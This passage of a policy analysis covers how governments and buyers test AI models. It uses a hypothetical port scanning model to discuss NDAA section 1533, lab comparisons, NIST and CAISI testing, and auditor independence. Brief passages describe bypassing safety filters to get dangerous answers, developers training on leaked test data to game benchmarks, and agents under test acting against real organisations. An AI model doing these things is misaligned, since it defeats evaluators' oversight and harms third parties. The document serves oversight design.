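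A second laboratory that packs its own containers can guard against a faulty central test. If it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing the bad model, and the two laboratories' mistakes are independent, the chance that both pass the model is 0.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the central test alone. The mistakes will not be independent if the second laboratory uses the first one's scans.

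The queue is harder to deal with. The central laboratory can test only the uses where an error does most harm and leave the others to accredited laboratories or to the ports. Someone then has to sort the uses by risk, and a port that wants a quick result has a reason to describe its use as low-risk.

### Section 1533 as a worked design

Congress wrote a mixed design into section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The full text is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The section creates a coordinator but provides no laboratory, test data or money.

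The coordinator is a cross-functional team headed by the department's chief digital and AI officer. Its members come from the offices of chief information officers and chief AI officers across the department, including those in the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. The services' acquisition executives and the under secretary for research and engineering also have representatives. The list does not include DOT&E, which oversees operational testing, but the secretary may add members. GAO reports that the chief digital and AI officer has worked under the research and engineering office since August 2025, so the team's head reports to an official who also has a representative on the team.

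The team has to write a standard framework for assessing models already in use, guidelines for models the department may adopt later, and a process for approving each use. The framework must contain performance standards, documentation requirements, test procedures, security requirements and time periods for validation. The team also matches the level of assessment to the risk, as the port's tiers do. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that oversight of AI "can't be ad hoc" as the technology spreads through defence.

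Functional leads are organisations that supply domain knowledge. The secretary designates them for particular areas of work, considering their expertise, their stake in the area and their ability to set assessment standards. The chief digital and AI officer is the lead for business systems and also gives guidance on commercial models. If the department ran ports, the functional lead for cargo might decide what counts as a fair test of a scanning model, within the common framework. A stake in the area can also be a drawback, since an organisation that badly wants a system to work is poorly placed to set the standard for that system.

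The framework must also include procedures for using assessments by other executive agencies. This covers tests by CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. The clause does not mention private laboratories or foreign institutes, so using a result from Britain's AISI would require a different procedure. The law also does not require anyone to accept another agency's assessment in a particular case.

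| Date | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | The secretary has designated the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | The team has finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The department has assessed every major AI system |
| 30 June 2030 | The secretary has named a successor organisation |
| 31 December 2030 | The team ends |

The fourth step is the most demanding. The department has to use the framework for the assessments, and the deadlines for the two are seven months apart. If 100 systems count as major, it must assess about 14 a month. Meanwhile, the department has aimed since January 2026 to adopt new frontier models within 30 days, so it may be adopting them for about 17 months before the framework is due.

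The definition of a major system may matter more than the dates. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or other departmental functions, and it is tied to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. A scanning model with five inspectors on each shift would probably fall short of 500 users, even though one miss could let a weapon into the country. A targeting aid for a small specialist cell could fall short too. The 2028 deadline does not apply to such systems, though the team can still write rules for them according to their risk.

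Public sources do not show whether the department set up the team on time. The law requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each step, so members of Congress should have heard by the start of July 2026, but such briefings are usually not public. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that CDAO now goes by the initials SIO and that experts wanted it to publish the kind of information it used to supply. The legal duty remains under the new name, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the first deadline was met.

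The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two other provisions of the same act. One requires policies on AI testing standards in the intelligence agencies, and the other creates a task force to set common requirements for isolated computing environments in which the Department of Defense can try out AI. Several intelligence agencies belong to the department, so one model could fall under two sets of testing rules. Unless the people who write those rules agree on terms and formats, the second set of testers will have to test the model from scratch.

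### When 91 per cent and 95 per cent agree

Two laboratories test the same version of the port's model, each on 200 contraband containers that its own staff packed. One reports a detection rate of 91 per cent and the other 95. The port requires 95, so it has one failure and one pass. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.91 × 0.09/200 + 0.95 × 0.05/200) = 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. The gap of 4 points is therefore 1.6 standard errors. Two laboratories with identical methods would differ by at least that much about 12 per cent of the time, so these two may well agree.

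The laboratories may disagree badly, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between their results runs from −1 to 9 points. Each laboratory would need about 630 containers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

The same two scores can lead to a different conclusion if both laboratories use the same 200 stored scans. Suppose the first counts 182 detections and the second 190, and they disagree on only eight scans. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way less than 1 per cent of the time. The choice of containers cannot explain the difference, because both laboratories used the same ones.

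The staff compare notes and find that the eight scans were almost black. The model flagged none of them, so the first laboratory counted eight misses. The second counted eight detections because the port's rules send every black scan to an inspector. Neither laboratory made an error, since the first measured only the model and the second measured the model together with the port's rule.

Sharing scans is the better way to find differences in method, but it provides little information about how well a system will perform on new containers. If the 200 shared scans are too easy, two laboratories can agree perfectly on them and both overestimate the detection rate in use.

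### Protocols, report formats and shared tools

The dispute over the black scans would have taken minutes to resolve if both reports had stated how they counted them. A protocol fixes such choices before the test, and a common report format records them afterwards. For the ports, a usable report would contain at least

- a digital fingerprint of the model file, with the threshold and other settings
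- the source of the test containers, who packed them, and how many there were of each kind
- the result for every scan, including those the software could not process
- the versions of the scanner and the test software
- who paid for the test and who could stop its publication.

The results for each scan are the item a vendor is most likely to resist providing. They are also the most useful item, because another laboratory can use them to recalculate the score under its own rules.

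Shared software makes many of these choices automatically. The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of programming libraries for testing models, initially those that classify images or find objects in them. When CDAO described it in 2024, one tool simulated realistic damage to images, another used a model's outputs to find probable errors in the labels, and a third turned results into a standard slide report. The libraries use common protocols for models, data and measures. Connecting three vendors' models to six test tools could take 18 pieces of software without these protocols, but takes nine with them, one for each model and each tool.

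Britain's AISI released Inspect, a comparable tool for language models, as open-source software in 2024. An evaluator specifies the tasks, how the model or agent attempts them, and how the results are scored. Inspect then runs the test and keeps a log. A second laboratory can rerun the same test or check the log for cheating. JATIC is less open. In 2024 CDAO offered access only to people with email addresses from the government, the military or certain research centres that work for the government.

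Shared tools can also hide a fault. If the software that loads the scans crops 2 centimetres from one edge, every laboratory that uses it will miss the pistols packed there, and comparing their results will not reveal the error. At least one laboratory should therefore use independently written software.

### Comparing laboratories with one another

An inter-laboratory comparison evaluates the laboratories that do the testing. A coordinator sends the same frozen model to several laboratories, asks each to measure its detection rate by the agreed method, and compares the results. Chemical and medical laboratories have done this with shared samples for decades.

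Suppose six laboratories each test the port's model on 200 containers of their own, and report 88, 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99 per cent. The average is about 94. With 200 containers, chance alone should give the results a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, but the actual figure is 4.0. The difference between laboratories must account for the rest:

√(4.0² − 1.7²) = 3.6 points.

Testing more containers would not remove this part of the uncertainty, because it comes from how each laboratory packs, scans and counts. A port relying on one laboratory's report should allow a margin of about 7.8 points either way, not the 3.3 calculated from the number of containers alone. A score of 97 per cent from one of these laboratories would therefore not show that the model meets the 95 per cent requirement.

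The comparison also shows that a vendor who can choose its own tester, and knows which of six such laboratories is the most lenient, would get a score about 4.6 points too high on average. A model that actually detects 91 per cent would then appear to pass. The ports can prevent this by choosing the laboratory themselves or having the coordinator assign it.

### Keeping shared test data secret

Comparisons work best when laboratories test on the same cases, but each laboratory that holds the secret scans is another place they can leak from. A leak would give developers the answers to a test that all the laboratories still trust. If ten laboratories each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

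The coordinator could give every laboratory the same 50 scans to reveal differences in method, and let each assemble 200 more that it keeps private. If a model scores 99 per cent on the shared scans and 90 per cent on the private ones at most laboratories, the shared scans have probably leaked or were always easier. Results from before the suspected leak can help distinguish the two. Alternatively, one organisation can keep the scans on its own computers and have vendors send their models there.

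### When one port can rely on another's test

Reciprocity means accepting another organisation's test results in place of one's own. A port that accepts another port's results saves money only if it can tell quickly whether those results apply. It should check that the model's digital fingerprint and settings match its own, that the other port's operating conditions cover its own, that the report gives results for each kind of cargo, and that the laboratory did well in a recent comparison with other laboratories. It also needs the other port to promise to pass on any fault it finds later.

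Often only part of the evidence will carry over. Suppose the second port has the first port's two types of scanner and a third type. It can accept the results for the first two and stage 59 containers on the third. It should probably also repeat some of the trial with inspectors, because its staff may respond to flags differently.

The second port should accept the results but make its own decision about whether to use the model. The first port might tolerate a model that misses one kind of drug because its sniffer dogs usually find that drug. If the second port has no dogs, it could reasonably refuse the model based on the same figures.

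Reciprocity can fail even when every condition holds, because an official who accepts someone else's test takes the blame if it was wrong and gets little credit for the money saved. The procedures that section 1533 requires could help, because an official who has followed a written procedure is easier to defend than one who merely trusted another agency.

### NIST as a central laboratory

NIST has run public tests of face-recognition software since 2000 and has taken new entries continuously since 2017. Developers send compiled programs, which NIST runs on its own computers against photographs the developers have never seen, including visa pictures and police mugshots. NIST publishes the results under the developers' names. This arrangement keeps both the developers' code and NIST's photographs secret, which removes two of the usual obstacles to outside testing.

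In 2019 NIST published results by race, sex and age for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, including some findings that a single buyer could hardly have produced. When the algorithms compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The size of the gap varied greatly between developers, and some algorithms from Asian companies did not show it for Asian faces. A police force that tested only the product it owned might have found the gap, but would not have learned that other products had smaller gaps.

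These tests measure only the software. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face-recognition search wrongly linked him to a shoplifting case. The police could not have learned from a laboratory score how their detectives would treat a doubtful match from a poor security video.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026 to grade models on reserved data, is broader. The road map from NIST (2026) describes one track for model providers, who submit models, and another for data providers, who submit unpublished data with a task to perform on them. A port could in principle act as a data provider and learn how leading models perform on its scans without showing the scans to any developer. NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

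The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, and MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists the subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST intends to expand to hundreds of tests over four phases but gives no dates. Protecting controlled government data is a goal for the finished programme, so a port with sensitive scans would have to wait. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. This is fair to developers, but a model for weapons screening could be tested after one that sorts personal photos. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor with a weak product can stay away unless buyers insist on a score.

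### A draft standard for the terms

Laboratories also need to use terms the same way. NIST's 2025 outline defines evaluation as the broad activity, testing as one strictly specified method of evaluation, and verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals. It notes that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with usage in other fields. If one laboratory says it "red-teamed" a model and means that it ran a list of 500 known attacks, while another means that five experts spent a month inventing new ones, a buyer who compares their reports will be misled.

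The outline prescribes no test methods, because NIST considers the field too unsettled. So even a finished standard would have given the ports only a common framework for writing a rule on how the two laboratories should count black scans.

NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 and planned to write a full draft and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposes the draft and its international counterpart takes it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than any other contributor. International agreement on vocabulary would make it easier for countries to exchange results, but reaching it is slow and agencies need the vocabulary now.

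### Joint tests between countries

The international network of AI institutes has used joint tests to find out why members get different results. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts missing from a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. In the third, in July 2025, members tested agents for fraud, cyber abilities and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers said they wanted to learn about methods of testing agents rather than compare the models.

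That order was sensible, because agents' results already depend heavily on the set-up and the grader, and translation adds another source of difference. If the port's paperwork agent catches 88 per cent of false declarations in English and 79 per cent in Korean, the agent may be weaker in Korean, the translator may have removed a clue, or the grader may be stricter. Two institutes with Korean-speaking staff could investigate by swapping translations and regrading a sample of each other's transcripts.

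Joint work between two institutes can go further than work among ten, because two can agree more easily on access and secrecy. AISI and CAISSI produced a shared finding on Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which other governments can use without rerunning the tests. If the two institutes used the same tools and tasks, though, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

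### Accreditation and the audit laws

Accreditation lets buyers know which laboratories are competent when many share the work. Most testing laboratories follow the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditor examines a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, and normally expects it to take part in inter-laboratory comparisons. Accreditors in many countries recognise one another's decisions, which makes it easier for one country to accept another's test results.

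Accredited private laboratories test encryption products for NIST and its Canadian partner, and the two governments review the reports and issue the certificates. This spreads the testing, but the reviews have sometimes taken a year or more, so part of the queue has moved from testing to review. An evaluation body for AI could avoid that by checking only a random sample of reports and removing laboratories that do poor work.

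For AI, the harder problem is deciding what to accredit a laboratory to do. An accreditor can check that a laboratory weighs samples correctly because everyone agrees on what a kilogram is. The ports have not yet agreed how to stage a contraband container. Until they do, an accreditor can confirm only that a laboratory follows its own procedure carefully. The six laboratories above could all have done so and still produced results 11 points apart.

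Illinois and California adopted laws on AI audits in 2026. Such laws create work for auditors, which makes it urgent to decide who is qualified to do it. A tester runs the model, whereas an auditor may check only whether a company did what it promised, by reading its records and interviewing staff. If the port's vendor promised to test each new version on 500 scans, an auditor can confirm that it did, but the model may still miss every pistol among engine parts.

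A port that receives an audit report should find out whether the auditor ran the model, who chose and paid the auditor, which version the audit covered, and whether anyone else has to accept the report. The clause on outside assessments in section 1533 covers only federal executive agencies, so it gives the Pentagon no procedure for using an audit that a private firm carried out under state law.

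## The powers, people, money and independence the body needs

Suppose the twenty ports set up a shared evaluation body, and one of the three vendors refuses to hand over its model. Instead, it offers an online account where testers can upload scans and see which ones the model flags. Whether that is enough depends on what the body has to find out.

### Access to the model, its data and its logs

| What the vendor provides | What testers can establish | What they still cannot |
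|---|---|---|
| An online account that returns flags | Detection and false-alarm rates on the scans they upload | Whether the port will run the same version |
| Scores and logs as well | How narrowly the model passed each case, and what it did in service | Whether an attacker who had the file could defeat it |
| The model file as well | Whether attacks and proofs succeed, without any scan leaving the building | Whether the test scans are new to the model |
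| Training data and records as well | Whether the scans are new, and which cargo is missing or mislabelled | How inspectors will respond to the flags |

With only an online account, the body may also be able to use each secret scan just once, because the vendor receives a copy.

Vendors can easily provide a model's scores, and seeing them can change the verdict. The port's model flagged 177 of 181 staged containers. If testers saw the scores, they might find that 20 of the 177 were only just above the threshold. If the scanner then lost a little brightness, the model could miss all 20, and the miss rate would rise from 2 to 13 per cent.

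For a general-purpose model, testers may also need a version without its safety filters. Suppose the ordinary version refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other 5 correctly. This shows that the filters usually work, but not how many of the questions the model could answer correctly without them. If it answers 60 correctly with the filters off, anyone who bypasses them can get many more correct answers than the first test suggested.

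Testers rarely get such access unless the contract requires it. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommended that defence testers get rights to a system's decision software, its learning processes and the data it generates. Claims of commercial secrecy had already prevented testers from examining the inner workings of several systems whose designs were otherwise open to inspection.

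The port's contract should therefore list the files the vendor must deliver, with dates and formats, and cover every later update. It should also let the port pass the files to the evaluation body and let the body publish its results.

Porter and colleagues also want systems to record data about themselves, so that testers can learn from missions they could not attend. At the port, this would mean saving every scan with its score, the model's version, the inspector's decision and a record of what any opened container held. At one megabyte each, 5,000 scans a day take up about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

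Such records allow a cautious form of release, which the study compares to the training of junior doctors. The organisation first approves the least risky task, under supervision, and the system records what it would have done with riskier ones. The port could let the model set the reading order and log which containers it would have released unread. After a year, the body could compare that log with what inspectors found.

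### Secure rooms and CAISSI's agreements

Some tests need data that the body cannot keep in an ordinary office, such as the port's file of recent weapon seizures. Without cleared staff and isolated computers, the body would have to test on older or public scans, and could say little about the methods smugglers use now. Isolation also protects outsiders, as AISI learned when agents under test acted against real organisations. A body that holds three vendors' models is also a target for thieves, so the vendors have good reason to ask how it guards their models.

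CAISSI has obtained much of this access by agreement. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let government evaluators test models before and after public release, and support tests in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. It had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which the parties have since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's directives, according to Politico reporting cited in the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*.

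The centre does not need its own expert on every danger, because evaluators from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. A shared body for ports could borrow customs officers and weapons specialists in the same way.

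This is better access than most buyers could negotiate alone, but it depends on the developers' consent. Public accounts of the agreements mention no penalty for a developer that withdraws, or that releases a model before the tests are finished.

### Authority to advise, to require tests or to stop a release

If the body can only advise, a port director who has already paid for a model may ignore its advice. If the body can require tests, nobody can release an untested model, but the director can still release one that did badly. The body can prevent that only if it has the power to stop releases.

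The Pentagon's rules on Responsible AI show how advice can go unfollowed. The department set out six basic tenets in a 2021 memo, including verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review of the policy, pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects cannot represent the department's 378 reported uses, and some were at an early stage. Still, the four officials knew of the tenets and could evidently proceed without meeting them.

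DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has more authority. By law, a major weapon programme cannot enter full production until it has completed an operational test, and DOT&E must approve the plan for that test. The office can't veto production, but it reports its findings to Congress.

Programme managers may be able to avoid even legally required tests by choosing another acquisition route. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for fielding new equipment. As of February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of the route's roughly 110 active efforts, according to Military Times (2026), summarising a June GAO report. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to sidestep tests the law requires, and GAO asked whether Congress should add the route to the office's mandate. The ports would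 face the same problem if their rules covered "new models" and a vendor called its replacement model maintenance.

No US body has a general power to stop the release of an AI model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

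Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a stricter bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review them and could get 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed the deadline.

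If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a mandatory review would need many Republican votes or the president's consent.

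The power to block releases can also do harm. On the port's earlier figures, a good model stops about 2.3 more contraband containers a month than inspectors alone, so if the body wrongly blocks that model for six months, about 14 more containers get through. Whether a veto is worth that risk depends on how much harm a bad model could do, so the case for one is much stronger for weapons targeting than for sorting customs forms.

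Government buyers can get a limited veto without any new law. If all twenty ports agree to buy only models that the body has tested and passed, a vendor that refuses testing loses those twenty customers but can still sell to others.

Governments may also intervene abruptly when they have no settled procedure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, calls the ban chaotic in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A regular power to stop releases would at least tie such a decision to a test, a stated threshold and a deadline.

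### Estimating how many testers the work takes

The number of testers a body needs depends on how many uses it has to assess and how much work each takes. The department's 378 reported uses give a starting point. The division by risk and the effort in this estimate are invented:

| Risk | Uses | Person-weeks for each | Total person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38 | 40 | 1,520 |
| Medium | 113 | 10 | 1,130 |
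| Low | 227 | 1 | 227 |
| All | 378 | | 2,877 |

If each tester works 44 weeks a year, assessing every use once within a year takes

2,877/44 = 65.4,

or about 65 staff. The low-risk uses are 60 per cent of the total but only 8 per cent of the work, so the body would save little by skipping them. How it sorts the uses matters far more. Moving ten of them from medium to high risk adds 300 person-weeks, or about seven people.

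The estimate leaves out updates. If each high-risk system has two updates a year, and each retest takes a quarter of the original effort, the body needs another 760 person-weeks. That raises the total to about 83 staff.

The deadline also affects how many people the body needs. Forty person-weeks of work in 30 days takes nine or ten people, if the work can be divided neatly. The length of access was disputed before the president signed his order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in industry wanted 14. The same work would take three or four people in 90 days, or 20 people in 14 days.

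Under the Gottheimer bill, a shortage of testers would weaken the veto. Suppose the NSA has ten people for these reviews, and they can finish one review within 30 days, or two if they get the extension. If three models arrive on the same day, at least one developer can release its model without a completed review. This could happen without coordination, since competitors often release models within weeks of each other.

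### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon has far fewer people for this work than the estimate suggests. GAO found that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April.

Three people working 44 weeks a year provide 132 person-weeks, enough for three of the high-risk assessments above. At 132 person-weeks a year, they would need almost 22 years to assess all 378 uses. This overstates the division's own workload, because it mainly guides the services and agencies, which have to find their own staff for the work, according to GAO. But three people can't give much guidance on 378 uses.

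The shortage also indirectly affected the department's council on Responsible AI, which lapsed in late 2024 because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI and government-wide work on risk. Four organisations told GAO that they had problems during the gap that joint discussion could have eased. When the council resumed, it still had no charter setting out roles and how often it meets, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

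The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing needs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The department may well write the charter, which costs almost nothing, but it seems less likely to fill the vacancies.

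Even an organisation with money may struggle to hire. Jon Elliott, who led testing at CDAO when the office was new, said that testers were always in short supply at the Defense Department and that people who also understood AI were in demand everywhere. In Harper's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, he said the department could either recruit AI specialists and teach them how it tests, or teach its existing testers how neural networks work. Existing testers have to unlearn some habits, such as judging reliability by driving a truck 5,000 miles round a track.

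A department also has to know whom it already employs. In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that needed AI skills, so it could not forecast its staffing needs. Nearly three years later GAO was still asking for someone to take charge of identifying them and set a timetable.

### What the Pentagon's test office lost

DOT&E shows what can happen to an established body. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law. Early press accounts put the loss of staff at about half. GAO's figures for civilian posts, as Military Times reports them, show a deeper cut:

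| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30, then 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

The last row is only a rough guide to workload, because the posts include administrators and not every post was filled. Before the cuts, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Counting only those posts, the load was 2.5 programmes per person, and it still rose by half. The office also lost its contractor support within seven days. Its budget was cut by almost 80 per cent, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

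Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year and speed up weapons deliveries. DOT&E's oversight list got shorter partly for harmless reasons, as some programmes had finished their tests, merged or been cancelled. Others left the list because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded faults, but found no confirmed case of this happening.

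The remaining staff are also less well matched to the work. They told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their background and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. The office closed the directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies, though it set up new units for cyber and space. For AI, the loss of specialists may matter more than the overall fall in staff numbers, because an expert in ships cannot easily judge whether the test data for a learned model are new to it.

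The office also lost rank. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal to a two-star general in dealings with the services. Lower-ranking staff now do those jobs on top of their own. According to Senator Warren's office, GAO linked the loss of rank to how relevant the services thought the testing office was to testing decisions. US bank regulators count such standing among the conditions for effective challenge.

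### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That implies a budget of roughly $80 million for the British institute. The two bodies don't do exactly the same work, so the ratio is not a measure of which spends its money better.

It does limit what CAISSI can take on. If a tester costs $250,000 a year, including salary, equipment and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. That cost per tester is invented but plausible. The 65 testers in the estimate above would cost about $16 million. At the same cost per tester, AISI's budget could pay for all 65 and leave more than $60 million for computing, secure rooms and research.

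A small budget also makes the body dependent on the developers whose models it tests. If CAISSI cannot afford to run a large model many times, it has to accept free computing from the developer, who can then decide how long each test may run. The evaluation body for the ports would do better to pay for its own computers, even if that means testing fewer models.

### Who appoints, pays and can silence the body

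An evaluation body can have good access and enough staff and still fail to report what it finds. The ports should therefore ask who can dismiss its head, who sets its budget and who can stop it from publishing.

CAISI is currently weak on all of these. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. As of 8 November, the head of NIST was acting director.

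In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's parent institute, NIST, still publishes some material, including draft guidance on uplift studies that it opened for comment on 24 November. Buyers have mainly lost the results for particular models.

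The centre is also moving closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

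There is a reasonable argument for the move, because a body that nobody consults has no effect, however independent it is, and people near the president hear about decisions in time to influence them. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. So far the evidence favours the critics, because the reports have stopped and the budget has not increased. But it is still early, and the order to pause came months before the reported transfer.

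The ports' evaluation body can have both influence and independence. Its head could attend the meetings where port directors decide what to buy, provided that fixed rules govern the tests and the publication of results. One rule could require the body to announce each test when it begins, so that anyone can count the missing reports. Without that rule, an official could hide failures. If the body tests 20 models in a year and 5 fail, an official who blocks four of the five bad reports leaves the public with 15 passes and one failure, and the failure rate appears to be 6 per cent instead of 25.

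Congress created DOT&E to be independent, and the law still protects its duties, but the secretary removed most of its staff with one memo. Congress asked for an account of the effects within 60 days, but the office had not supplied it by May 2026. A law that protects an evaluation body should therefore set a minimum budget or number of staff as well as duties.

Private auditors have a different weakness. They can look closely at the work of a company that hires them, but may lose the contract after a harsh report. On 3 December the White House met the companies that signed its voluntary AI accord in September. The companies agreed that each would have its own safety team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review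 their compliance by the end of January. If government appointed the auditors from a list and the companies paid into a common fund, the pressure on auditors to soften their reports would largely disappear.

### A secret benchmark

Executive Order 14409 raises the question of secrecy most sharply, because the test itself is classified. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models are above a certain threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models", which the government may then ask to examine early. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

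Secrecy has advantages. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, and attackers could use a detailed public report to learn which model to use and for what. The Pentagon gave a similar reason when it withdrew 25 years of weapons-testing reports from public view in 2026. It argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and identify American weaknesses, according to a Responsible Statecraft article summarised in Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*.

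The earlier port example shows how much such a detail could help smugglers. The model detected 98 per cent of contraband in dry cargo, 68 per cent in refrigerated cargo and 95 per cent overall. About 182 contraband containers arrive each year, so the model misses about 9. If the body published the separate rates and every smuggler switched to refrigerated containers, the model would miss about 58.

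But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Suppose the secret benchmark has 100 tasks and a threshold of 80, but 10 of the tasks are broken and unsolvable. A model that solves 85 per cent of the sound tasks scores 76 or 77 and is not designated. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI found faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks in a public benchmark that experts had already checked.

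The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, act as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. But they depend on government sponsors and might hesitate to embarrass them. The centres are more likely to find a broken task than to challenge the whole approach.

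Parts of the process can be public, such as the rules for who tests what and when, which would give an attacker little help. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's role, asked in June for CAISSI's research to be published "to the extent possible". Office of Senator Budd (2026) gives the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, because American businesses learned from them about security flaws in models they might have adopted.

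The ports' body could separate public from restricted information in a similar way. It would publish its methods, the versions it tested, the number of cases and whether each model passed. It would send the detection rates for each kind of cargo only to the ports, which need them to decide where to add inspectors, and keep the test scans to itself. A second team with the same clearances would rerun a sample of the tests each year and report directly to the port authorities, so that people other than the secret test's authors could find errors in it.
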